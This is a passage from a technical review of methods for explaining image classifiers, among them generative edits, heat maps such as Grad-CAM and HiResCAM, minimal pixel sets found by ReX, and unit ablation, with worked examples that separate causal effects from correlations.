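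They applied this to a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, using one number in the first group and seven in the second. Changing the first number opened or closed the loops that distinguish an 8 from a 3, and the prediction changed accordingly. Changing the other numbers altered features such as thickness and slant but not the prediction. In a second test, on pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing a number from the first group with a random value greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while replacing one from the second group had almost no effect.

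O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measure dependence with mutual information, which normally measures correlation. Here it measures causal influence because the generator draws all the numbers independently, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments at random, so no confounder affects both the numbers and the output. This reasoning applies to the generator's numbers, each of which may not match a single property in the world. If bicycles and cars always appeared together in the training pictures, one number could control both, and the method could not show which of them the network uses.

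*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which works on larger and more realistic pictures. It trains a generator together with the classifier, and penalises it when the classifier gives different outputs for a photograph and the generator's reconstruction of it. The generator has many internal "style" numbers, and a program searches them in four steps:

1. Take photographs that the classifier does not assign to the target class, such as "cat".
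2. In each photograph, move every style number up and down and record the change in the cat score.
3. Select the number and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the photographs in which that change had a large effect, then repeat the search on the rest.

People then look at the edited pictures to work out what each number controls. For a classifier of perceived age, every participant in a user study used the word "glasses" to describe the effect of the top-ranked number.

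The researchers tested how often changing up to ten of these numbers would change the prediction, using 1,000 pictures for each classifier. The prediction changed for 93.9% of pictures for perceived age and 91.2% for healthy and sick leaves, but only 25.0% for cats and dogs, which rose to 94% with 40 numbers. For retinal scans it changed for 100%, compared with 0% when they trained the generator without the classifier. That generator had produced only healthy-looking retinas, so its pictures could not show how disease affects the output.

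Training the generator with the classifier might produce a style number that combines a visible change, such as glasses, with faint changes that the classifier detects but people don't notice. Participants would then attribute the combined effect to the glasses. The researchers also stress that their edits explain the classifier and don't show what would change the true label.

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, present DiffEx, a method that doesn't require training a new generator for each classifier. It uses a vision-language model to list properties for a type of picture, from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". An off-the-shelf editor adds each property to sample photographs, and the program ranks the properties by the classifier's average score. To save time, it tests specific properties only under the highest-scoring general ones, so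 it would miss an influential property listed under a low-scoring one.

Kazimi and colleagues found that adding a collar makes a cat-or-dog classifier more likely to predict "dog". They suggest that more of the dogs than cats in the training pictures wore collars. A person might not have thought to test for this kind of shortcut.

In a user study of DiffEx, 35 people had to identify the property that had changed in edited bird pictures. They chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. But the DiffEx participants saw the name of the property next to the picture, while the others had to work it out. The study shows that seeing the name helps people identify the property, which is not evidence that DiffEx finds the true causes of a prediction more often than the other methods.

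### When the editor changes something else

An intervention must change one property and hold the others fixed, but editing models often fail to do this. When Penzel and Denzler asked their model to darken or brighten the background and keep the fur unchanged, it sometimes changed the animal more than the background. In another case, it adjusted the background correctly but replaced the animal. For further background tests, they replaced the model with a simple formula that darkens or brightens pixels near the edge of the picture. The formula assumes the animal is in the centre, so it can still affect parts of the animal that are not.

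Some made-up numbers show how a side effect can look like a cause. Suppose that a network uses only ear shape, and gives a cat score of 0.9 for pointed ears and 0.1 for floppy ones. An editor that darkens the fur of floppy-eared dogs also makes the ears pointed in 30% of the pictures. The average cat score rises from 0.1 to

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

Fur colour appears to have an effect of 0.24, although the network ignores it. The shuffle test would not detect this mistake, because it was meant only to rule out noise. If the ears become more pointed as the fur darkens, the output changes systematically with the edit.

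Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well their edits avoided unrelated changes. The average rating was 3.2 for both birds and faces. The researchers acknowledge that unrelated changes could affect the classifier's score and are a particular concern in medical images. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) also reports that its method does not effectively separate the effects of different attributes.

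An editor's side effects can be systematic, because the editor, like the generators that Goyal and colleagues used, can learn correlations from its training pictures. If most black animals in those pictures were cats, an instruction to blacken a dog's fur might also make its face more like a cat's. Penzel and Denzler accept that the causal hierarchy theorem applies to their editor, so learning to reproduce its training pictures doesn't guarantee correct edits. They point out that its training included artificial before-and-after pairs, which give it some information about interventions, but they think few of those pairs showed background edits.

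Sometimes it isn't clear which side effects count as errors. Bjøru and colleagues let make-up change the eyebrows too, and in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), age affects grey hair. An edit that makes a young face look old should therefore also turn the hair grey, unless the question is whether the classifier responds to wrinkles alone. To make such linked edits, the 2020 paper assumes that the true causal graph of the attributes is known and estimates the strength of each link from data. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) also bases its edits on a causal model, because a generator that only samples from observed data misses the further effects of an intervention.

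Researchers who have the object itself can photograph it in different positions instead of using an image editor. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them as they rotated. CLIP matched each toy to its correct name most strongly from the side and least strongly from the front or back. Because the photographs weren't edited, no editor could have altered a toy's ears or skin by accident. But rotation also changes which parts are visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether CLIP responds to the angle itself or to a part being hidden, such as the elephant's trunk.

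When nobody can rearrange the things in a photograph, the main safeguard is to look at the edited pictures. This works when the edit replaces a dog, but less well for a retinal scan, where a small unintended change might affect the classifier's output and only a specialist would notice it.

An edit also tests only the property that someone chose. Penzel and Denzler's method needs a named property, so a network that passed tests of fur colour and background could still depend on collars. Automatic searches widen the choice, but StylEx can only find properties that its generator can draw, and DiffEx can only test those that its vision-language model lists. Kazimi and colleagues warn that this list may miss important properties in specialised fields such as medicine.

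## Heat maps and minimal sets of pixels: which question they answer

A heat map assigns a number to each location in the picture, so no one has to name a property to test, such as fur colour, as they would for an edit. The number describes either a correlation or an effect, depending on what the method changes to compute it.

### What each method changes

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) divides heat-map methods into two groups. Propagation methods work backwards from the output through the network's layers, while perturbation methods run the network on many altered copies of the picture. Dividing the methods more finely, by the size and location of the change, separates correlation from causation better.

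| Method | What changes | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | Each pixel, by an infinitesimal amount | How fast the class score changes |
| Occlusion | One region at a time, replaced by a filler | The drop in the class score |
| RISE | Random parts of the picture, replaced by a filler | The average score when the pixel is visible |
| LIME | Random combinations of regions, replaced by a filler | The region's weight in a simple model of the scores |
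| Grad-CAM | Activations, by an infinitesimal amount | Activations weighted by average gradients |

LIME divides the picture into clusters of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random combinations of clusters, runs the network on each resulting image, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the score from which clusters are visible. If one cluster contains both the bird's head and some sky, LIME can't separate their effects on the score.

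The first four methods all describe interventions on pixels, but small and large interventions can give different results. Suppose a classifier's lemon score equals the total amount of yellow in a picture, up to a maximum of 100. If a picture has 150 units of yellow, all in the lemon, the gradient is zero at every pixel and the gradient map is blank, even though hiding the whole lemon lowers the score by 100.

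Grad-CAM is harder to classify because it leaves the picture alone.

### Grad-CAM as an intervention on activations

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM works only on networks that average each map in the last convolutional layer to a single number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. According to Draelos and Carin's *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets are built this way.

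Let Aₖ(i) be the activation at location i of map k, Z the number of locations, wₖ the weight of map k for the class, and b the bias. The class score is

s = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i) = b + Σᵢ [(1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i)].

The right-hand side groups the same terms by location, so the square bracket is the contribution of location i. Setting every activation at that location to zero removes its bracket and leaves the others unchanged, so the score drops by exactly the amount in the bracket.

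Grad-CAM computes the same amount. The gradient of the score is wₖ/Z everywhere in map k, so its average over the map is also wₖ/Z. Multiplying this average by the activations and summing over the maps gives the bracket. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM and CAM agree for such networks, apart from a constant factor. The causal reading follows from this algebra. Before ReLU removes the negative numbers, the map shows what one intervention at each location would do, without anyone having to carry it out.

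The bullmastiff example illustrates this with two activation maps, A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] for the dog's face and A₂ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] for the cat. Suppose the network averages each map, giving 1 and 0.5, and weights the averages by 2 and −4. The bullmastiff score is then 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, and Grad-CAM before ReLU gives [[2, −2], [0, 0]]. Zeroing the top-left activations lowers the score by 2, to −2, and zeroing the top-right activations raises it by 2, to 2.

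So for these networks, it is wrong to say that Grad-CAM shows only correlation. But AlRegib and Prabhushankar's example used VGG-16, which ends in three dense layers. A dense layer has separate weights for each location, and Grad-CAM averages out the differences between them. In the original version of the example, the gradient at the dog's face was 0.8. If the network had ended in a single dense layer with those gradients as its weights, zeroing the face would have lowered the score by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, while Grad-CAM gave 2.

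Draelos and Carin correct this with HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient and so gives 3.2. HiResCAM is guaranteed to match the effect of zeroing a location if the network ends in one dense layer. If the network has several dense layers with non-linear steps between them, as VGG-16 does, neither method is guaranteed to match that effect.

People may prefer the less accurate heat map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers a Grad-CAM map and a HiResCAM map for each of 250 combinations of picture and class, using a network for which HiResCAM is exact. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and better focused on the object.

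Like Counterfactual-CAM, even an exact map describes only one class's score, so it doesn't show whether the prediction would change.

### Why the argument stops at the activations

The activation at one location depends on a wide patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlap. Hiding a region of the image therefore changes many activations, including some that were zero.

A heat map can show a network's activations correctly without predicting how a change to the picture will affect the score. For example, a toy edge detector takes a row of four pixels as input. Its activations are the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and its score is their sum. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, the activations are 0, 1 and 0, so an exact map marks only the middle. Blacking out the last pixel, which lies outside the marked area, changes the row to 0, 0, 1, 0 and the activations to 0, 1 and 1,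 which doubles the score.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured this kind of mismatch on a realistic network. They trained a variant of VGG-16 whose dense layers receive nothing from the bottom nine of the last convolutional layer's 14 rows of activations, so the bottom 24% of the picture cannot affect the output. The network still reached 66.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this restriction.

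They then made 100 pictures by joining the top of one photograph to the bottom of another from the same class, and generated 100 more that show one animal above another. For each method, they computed the share of the map that lay in the blind strip. This share is the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 49%.

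| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Any value above zero in the strip is an error, since the strip cannot affect the network's score. These errors occur because Grad-CAM uses a single weight for a whole activation map. If a filter responds to fur, and fur at the top of the picture raises the score, Grad-CAM also marks fur at the bottom. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens on average in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters.

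HiResCAM has the opposite problem. It leaves the bottom 61% of the picture blank, although only the pixels in the bottom 24% cannot affect the output. The pixels in between can, because activations higher up in the feature map depend on them. HiResCAM correctly shows which activations the dense layers don't use, but enlarging its map to the size of the picture wrongly implies that none of the pixels in the blank area affect the output.

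The argument also fails for named features such as "the dog's face", a description that a person adds after looking at the map. Zeroing the hundreds of activations at a location removes whatever they encode about colour, shape and texture all at once.

### Three tests of heat maps

If a map depends on what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change it. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and also trained networks on randomly labelled pictures. According to Draelos and Carin's summary of the results, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Gradient × Input still produced convincing maps. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the picture, so the outlines of objects can survive even when the gradient is meaningless.

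A method that fails this test can't be a good guide to what the network has learned, but passing proves much less. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, yet it marked the blind strip in the 2024 experiment. Its maps depend on the weights but don't always reflect the effect of each location.

A more direct test removes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures the drop in accuracy. But the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may make the network fail. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) addressed this by replacing the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test pictures, and training a new network after each removal. Several popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, a retrained ResNet-50 still reached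 about 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% on complete pictures.

Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the new network is not the one the map explains. Suppose that the beak and the wing each identify a bird's species, and that the original network uses only the beak. An accurate map highlights the beak. If researchers then cover every beak and retrain, the new network learns to use the wing and loses no accuracy, so the accurate map scores badly. The method is closer to a test of the data than of the network, because it measures whether the removed pixels held information about the label that the remaining pixels lack.

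Hesse and colleagues (2023) avoided retraining by using *FunnyBirds*, a set of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes. Each bird has five kinds of part: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can redraw the scene without a given part and show what was behind it, so there is no hole to fill. For 24 combinations of network and explanation method, they compared the importance that the explanation gave to each part with the drop in the class score after its removal. Of the three tests, this one most directly measures the effect of a visible part on the network under study. But it requires a scene that software can redraw, and it removes whole parts, so it doesn't separate the effect of a wing's shape from that of its colour.

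### What replaces the hidden pixels

Hiding a pixel always means setting it to some other value. For photographs, the researcher has to choose that value, and the choice can decide the answer. Suppose a network recognises black swans by the amount of black in the picture. Painting the swan black leaves the score almost unchanged, so the bird appears not to matter, while painting it white lowers the score sharply. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions: how the score changes when the bird is painted black, and how it changes when the bird is painted white.

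Black, grey, blur, another photograph or a generated background can fill a hidden region. A plain colour is easy to reproduce but can create edges, as in the toy network above. A generated background looks more natural but can bring back whatever usually accompanies the visible part, as when a model puts a bicycle back next to a car. A causal claim about a hidden region has to include what replaced it, as with the grass behind the cow.

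### Pixels as actual causes

Some researchers look for a set of pixels with a defined causal role instead of scoring every location. They use the theory of actual causality, which Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed to say what caused a particular event. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a version with three conditions. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

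1. X really had those values, and the outcome really happened.
2. With some other values for X, the outcome would not have happened, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at the values they really had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

The clause about fixed variables deals with backup causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead, so asking only what would have happened without her throw wrongly rules it out as a cause. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause.

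Chockler and colleagues apply the theory to a single picture. Each pixel is a variable with two values, visible and hidden, and the outcome is whether the network still predicts P. Hiding one pixel doesn't change another, so the clause about fixed variables has no work to do. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define three kinds of set:

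- A sufficient set is enough for the prediction P when every other pixel is hidden.
- A necessary set is one whose removal changes the prediction when every other pixel is visible.
- A complete set is both sufficient and necessary.

Each set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same requirement.

In the original picture, the actual causes of P are the necessary sets. Chockler and colleagues prove that when every pixel is hidden and the network predicts something else, the absence of a sufficient set is an actual cause of the network's failure to predict P. Sufficient sets therefore answer "which pixels are enough for P?", and necessary sets answer "which pixels would have to be hidden for the prediction to change?"

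### Three pixels, none of them needed

Suppose a picture has three pixels, A, B and C, and the network predicts P if A is visible or if B and C are both visible. The network predicts P for the complete picture, and it still predicts P when any one pixel is hidden, because the other two are always enough. Occluding one pixel at a time would therefore produce a blank heat map.

The two sufficient sets, {A} and {B, C}, share no pixels. To change the prediction, we have to hide at least one pixel from each, so the necessary sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Both contain A, so they are also sufficient and hence complete. The set {B, C} is not complete, since A alone still gives P when B and C are hidden.

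Responsibility measures how much a pixel matters, and it has two definitions. Chockler and colleagues use 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, uses the older definition, 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this variable makes a difference. The table also includes the Shapley value, with a score of 1 for P and 0 otherwise.

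| Pixel | Effect of hiding it alone | 1 / size of smallest sufficient set | 1 / (1 + other changes needed) | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The four columns differ because they describe different interventions on the same network, so calling a heat map "causal" is not enough to explain what its numbers mean.

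Real pictures also contain several sufficient sets. Chockler and Halpern imagine a picture that a network could recognise as a cat from the ears and nose, from the tail and hind paws, or from the front paws and fur. They criticise Mothilal and colleagues' (2021) definition because it would accept only the three combinations together as the explanation. Their criticism is persuasive if the question is what was enough for "cat". But someone who wants to know how to stop the network from predicting "cat" needs a set of pixels that, when changed, disrupts all three combinations.

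### How ReX searches

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ subsets, and Chockler and colleagues prove that checking whether a given set is a minimal sufficient one is intractable in general. Their program, ReX, approximates the answer in five steps:

1. Divide the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the network on every combination of visible rectangles, with the rest hidden, and record which combinations still give P.
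3. Give each rectangle a responsibility, and divide the rectangles in the smallest successful combination into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
4. Stop when the rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results into a map.
5. Starting from a hidden picture, reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the network predicts P.

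(The pseudocode for the third step counts hidden rectangles, as the older definition does. For two rectangles that are needed together it would give each a responsibility of 1, but the example in the text gives each 1/2.)

The last step guarantees that the revealed pixels are sufficient with the chosen filler, because the program has just run the network on them, but the set may not be minimal. The search also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues say that this assumption can fail when an important pixel has only unimportant neighbours, though they have not seen this in practice. If a network really depended on scattered pixels, as the maps of Chowdhury and colleagues might suggest, ReX could miss them.

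One picture shows a bus with a person standing in front of it. ReX finds that the rear tyre alone is enough for ResNet-50 to predict "bus". The front tyre is not quite enough on its own, but it is enough when a small piece of the rear tyre is added.

To compare ReX with other methods, the researchers revealed pixels in the order given by each method's map until the classifier returned to its original prediction. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet picture that had to be revealed.

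| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Large | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three networks. Its advantage over Grad-CAM was small on ConvNeXt and very large on ViT, a network that divides the picture into patches instead of using convolutions. Chockler and colleagues state that their explanations average 3–5% of the picture, but this is true only for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt; explanations for ViT took up 14–22% across their four datasets. ReX had some advantage because it searches for small sufficient sets, while the other methods were built to score regions.

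They also rate a method higher when more of its pixels lie inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. On one dataset, 64% of ReX's pixels did so for ResNet-50, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. On another, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 67% against 62%. Draelos and Carin reject this measure altogether, for a convincing reason. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct explanation marks the tracks and gets a low score. Once we trust an explanation, we can learn something about the network from its overlap with the object, but we can't use that overlap to show that the explanation is correct.

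Having several sufficient sets in a picture also affects the deletion test, in which a faster drop in the score is better. ReX found four separate sufficient sets in a picture of a starfish. Revealing pixels in ReX's order restored the score quickly, giving an insertion value of 0.97. But the deletion value was 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a bison with only one marked region. The starfish score fell slowly because deleting one sufficient set leaves the others in place. A poor deletion result can therefore come from a picture with several sufficient sets as well as from a bad map.

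### Why complete sets can cover most of the picture

A small sufficient set of pixels reproduces the predicted class, but usually not the network's confidence in it. Kelly and Chockler describe a picture that ResNet-50 classifies as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. A tiny sufficient set gives the same class with a confidence of 0.04. That is the highest score among the 1,000 classes, but it is weak evidence that these pixels explain the original prediction.

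Sufficient sets are also fragile. For a picture of a ladybird, adding 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both figures) from the same photograph to a sufficient set changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt, even though the complete photograph is classified as a ladybird. So a set that is sufficient with a plain filler may not be sufficient with other surroundings. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define sets that must work with several fillers, and show that a set that works whatever the other pixels contain matches an older notion from logic, the abductive explanation. Their experiments, however, use a single constant filler.

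They also look for complete sets with at least the original confidence. For the washbasin, such a set had a confidence of 0.757, and hiding those pixels changed the prediction to "toilet seat". They then add what they call adjustment pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. The resulting set covered 82% of the picture.

Across three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the picture on average, and the sets that matched the original confidence covered about 53%. Ranking the pixels with Grad-CAM or LIME instead produced confidence-matching sets that covered 59% and 54%, respectively. The three methods differ much less in matching the original confidence than in finding a small sufficient set.

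The prediction depends on much less of the picture than the 53%, which measures how widely the network's exact confidence depends on the picture. That confidence depends on all the pixels, including many that raise or lower it slightly. In the washbasin picture, the complete set gave too high a confidence, so the program lowered it by adding pixels, starting with the least responsible. Each of these has little effect, so it took a great many of them. A smaller matching set may exist, because the program adds pixels one by one in a fixed order and doesn't look for a smaller combination.

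### Which property of the region mattered

Sani and colleagues object to heat maps because the shape and the pattern of a wing occupy the same place. The same objection applies to sufficient and necessary sets of pixels, because hiding pixels removes every property of a region at once.

Imagine two networks that both give a bird a score of 0.9 for its species, one using the shape of the wing and the other its pattern. Hiding the wing lowers both scores to 0.2, and both networks have the same sufficient set, the wing. Repainting the wing in a plain colour without changing its outline leaves the score at 0.9 for the network that uses shape, but lowers it to 0.2 for the one that uses pattern.

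Finding a minimal set of pixels proves that those pixels are enough for the network to assign the class, which is a causal fact about the network. The claim that the network recognises a bird by its wing pattern goes further, and testing it requires changing the pattern. Kelly and Chockler don't present their sets as easier to interpret than other explanations. But the sets can narrow the search for the features the network uses. If the rear tyre of a bus is enough, a researcher can then edit the tyre's colour, tread and roundness.

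### Inputs that cause one another

Named properties clearly can affect each other, as when make-up changes the look of the eyebrows, so explanations that use them instead of pixels have to account for these effects. Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels can be treated as independent because an object in front of the camera covers some pixels and leaves the rest as they were. Pixels in photographs correlate strongly, but this is because of the scene, not because one pixel acts on another. Chockler and Halpern are less sure that pixels never affect each other, and call for methods that can handle such links.

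Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) developed a method for this situation in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. A user supplies a causal model of the inputs, which must all be yes-or-no variables. In a loan example, high expenses can lead to a negative cash flow, which can leave the bank with an unsecured risk. When the method changes one input, the inputs that depend on it change too, unless the method holds them at their actual values, as in the example of Suzy and Billy. The method finds every minimal set of inputs that is an actual cause of the network's prediction.

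They applied it to a network that selects households in the US food assistance programme for benefit checks. With the causal model, the median number of causes per household was 23. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were spurious according to the causal model. In tests on artificial data, treating the inputs as independent recovered only a third of the true minimal causes.

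Whether the extra causes are mistakes depends on the question being asked, as it did for Shapley values. An explanation that treats the inputs as independent can correctly describe how the network responds to them and still mislead the household about what could have turned out differently.

The method is also far from ready for photographs. It finished all its runs within three minutes on artificial models with up to 28 variables, but a small photograph has about 50,000 pixels. The method would best suit a classifier that first marks named concepts as present or absent and then predicts the class from them. Chockler and colleagues note that their own independence assumption may fail for such classifiers. Someone would still have to supply the causal graph that connects the concepts.

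## Units inside the network that accompany a class and units that produce it

A network computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the class scores. A unit is one source of these numbers, either a single neuron or a channel (one filter with its activation map). A unit can be active in every picture of a cow and no other picture, yet not affect the cow score because the later layers give it a weight of zero.

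### Measuring what a unit accompanies

Class selectivity compares a unit's activity across classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cows and 0.2 on everything else has a selectivity of 2.8 / 3.2 = 0.875. The value is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

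Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measure how closely a unit's activity overlaps with a concept such as snow. They mark the positions where the unit's activity is in its top 1% across all pictures, and a second network marks the positions that show the concept. The overlap is the number of positions with both marks divided by the number with at least one. Even good matches have low values, because the unit's marks cover only 1% of positions. If snow covered 20%, the overlap could not exceed 5%. Bau and colleagues list matches of 4% or more.

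Researchers also look at the pictures that activate a unit most. All three methods use unaltered pictures and an unaltered network, so they measure association. To measure a causal effect, a researcher changes the unit's output and runs the later layers again. Deletion, also called ablation, sets the output to zero, and steering sets it to another value.

### Deleting selective units

Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time from networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet, and measured how much each deletion raised the loss on test pictures. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, while the later layers showed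 no relationship. Deleting selective units from the ImageNet network did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

These results concern the loss over all classes, which can hide a large effect on one class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a deletion that reduced one class's accuracy from 80% to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on a subset of classes.

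Bau and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each class separately. In a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they deleted the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time. For "ski resort", they ranked the units by the damage on training pictures, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new pictures. The middle column below shows the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes, for which guessing gives 50%.

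| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

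Bau and colleagues also report that most of the important units are more active for the class they support. This is compatible with the findings of Morcos and colleagues, who started from the units that are more active for a class rather than from the important ones. Suppose 100 units are more active for ski resorts, and 18 of the 20 important units are among them. Then 90% of the important units accompany the class, but only 18% of the units that accompany it are important.

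Deleting the "snow" unit shows that the unit matters for classifying ski resorts, but not that it matters because it detects snow. Its name comes from the overlap measure, and the unit might respond to any bright, smooth surface.

### Optimised images

What activates a unit is also a causal question, with the unit's activity as the outcome. Photographs that strongly activate a unit may not be enough to identify the cause. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a unit that responds only to eyes will seem to respond to faces.

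Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, propose generating a picture that activates the unit. A program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activity, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. If only the eyes raise the activity, nothing in this process favours adding the rest of a face. They argue that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

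The argument is sound for unrestricted optimisation, but unrestricted optimisation mostly produces noisy patterns that never occur in photographs. To get recognisable images, researchers penalise fine detail, require the image to still activate the unit when slightly shifted or rotated, or use a generator trained on real pictures. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that strong restrictions can reintroduce misleading correlations. A single optimised image can also show just one of the things that activate a unit. For example, one image suggested that a unit responded to the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. A more varied set of images suggested that it responded to fur texture, and a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated it.

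Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict the effect of an intervention. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in the network InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, both partly covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels. The square was placed where it reduced the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Five groups of 50 people took part online, and four of the groups also saw nine reference images for the unit.

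Participants who saw optimised images chose correctly 68% of the time, against 60% for those who saw no reference images and 50% for guessing. But accuracy was nearly as high, at 66–67%, with ordinary photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given about 63%, without any knowledge of the unit.

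This is good evidence that optimised images give people little practical advantage, but it is a weaker test of the original argument. A large square often covers both a dog's eyes and much of its face, so participants rarely had to tell the two apart. Ordinary photographs may also have had an advantage as references because the test pictures were the same kind of photograph.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

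Some units respond to unrelated things, such as one that Olah and colleagues found to respond to both animal faces and car bodies. Many researchers now study features learned by a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a separate network that rewrites the activations x at each location in a layer as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ_k z_k d_k.

Here b is a constant, d_k is the fixed direction of feature k, and z_k is the feature's activity, which is zero for most features at any one location. Deleting feature k removes z_k d_k from the sum. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this to gene-knockout experiments in genetics.

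*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) shows that a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the classifier's output. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt to recognise 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy, and trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last stage. For three of the eight features tested, the 50 image patches that activated the feature most all came from one class (the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8). Sharma then deleted each feature and, separately, blurred the part of the picture where it was most active.

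| Change | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the feature at every location | 0.098 | 0% |
| Delete a random feature at every location | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the most active patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |

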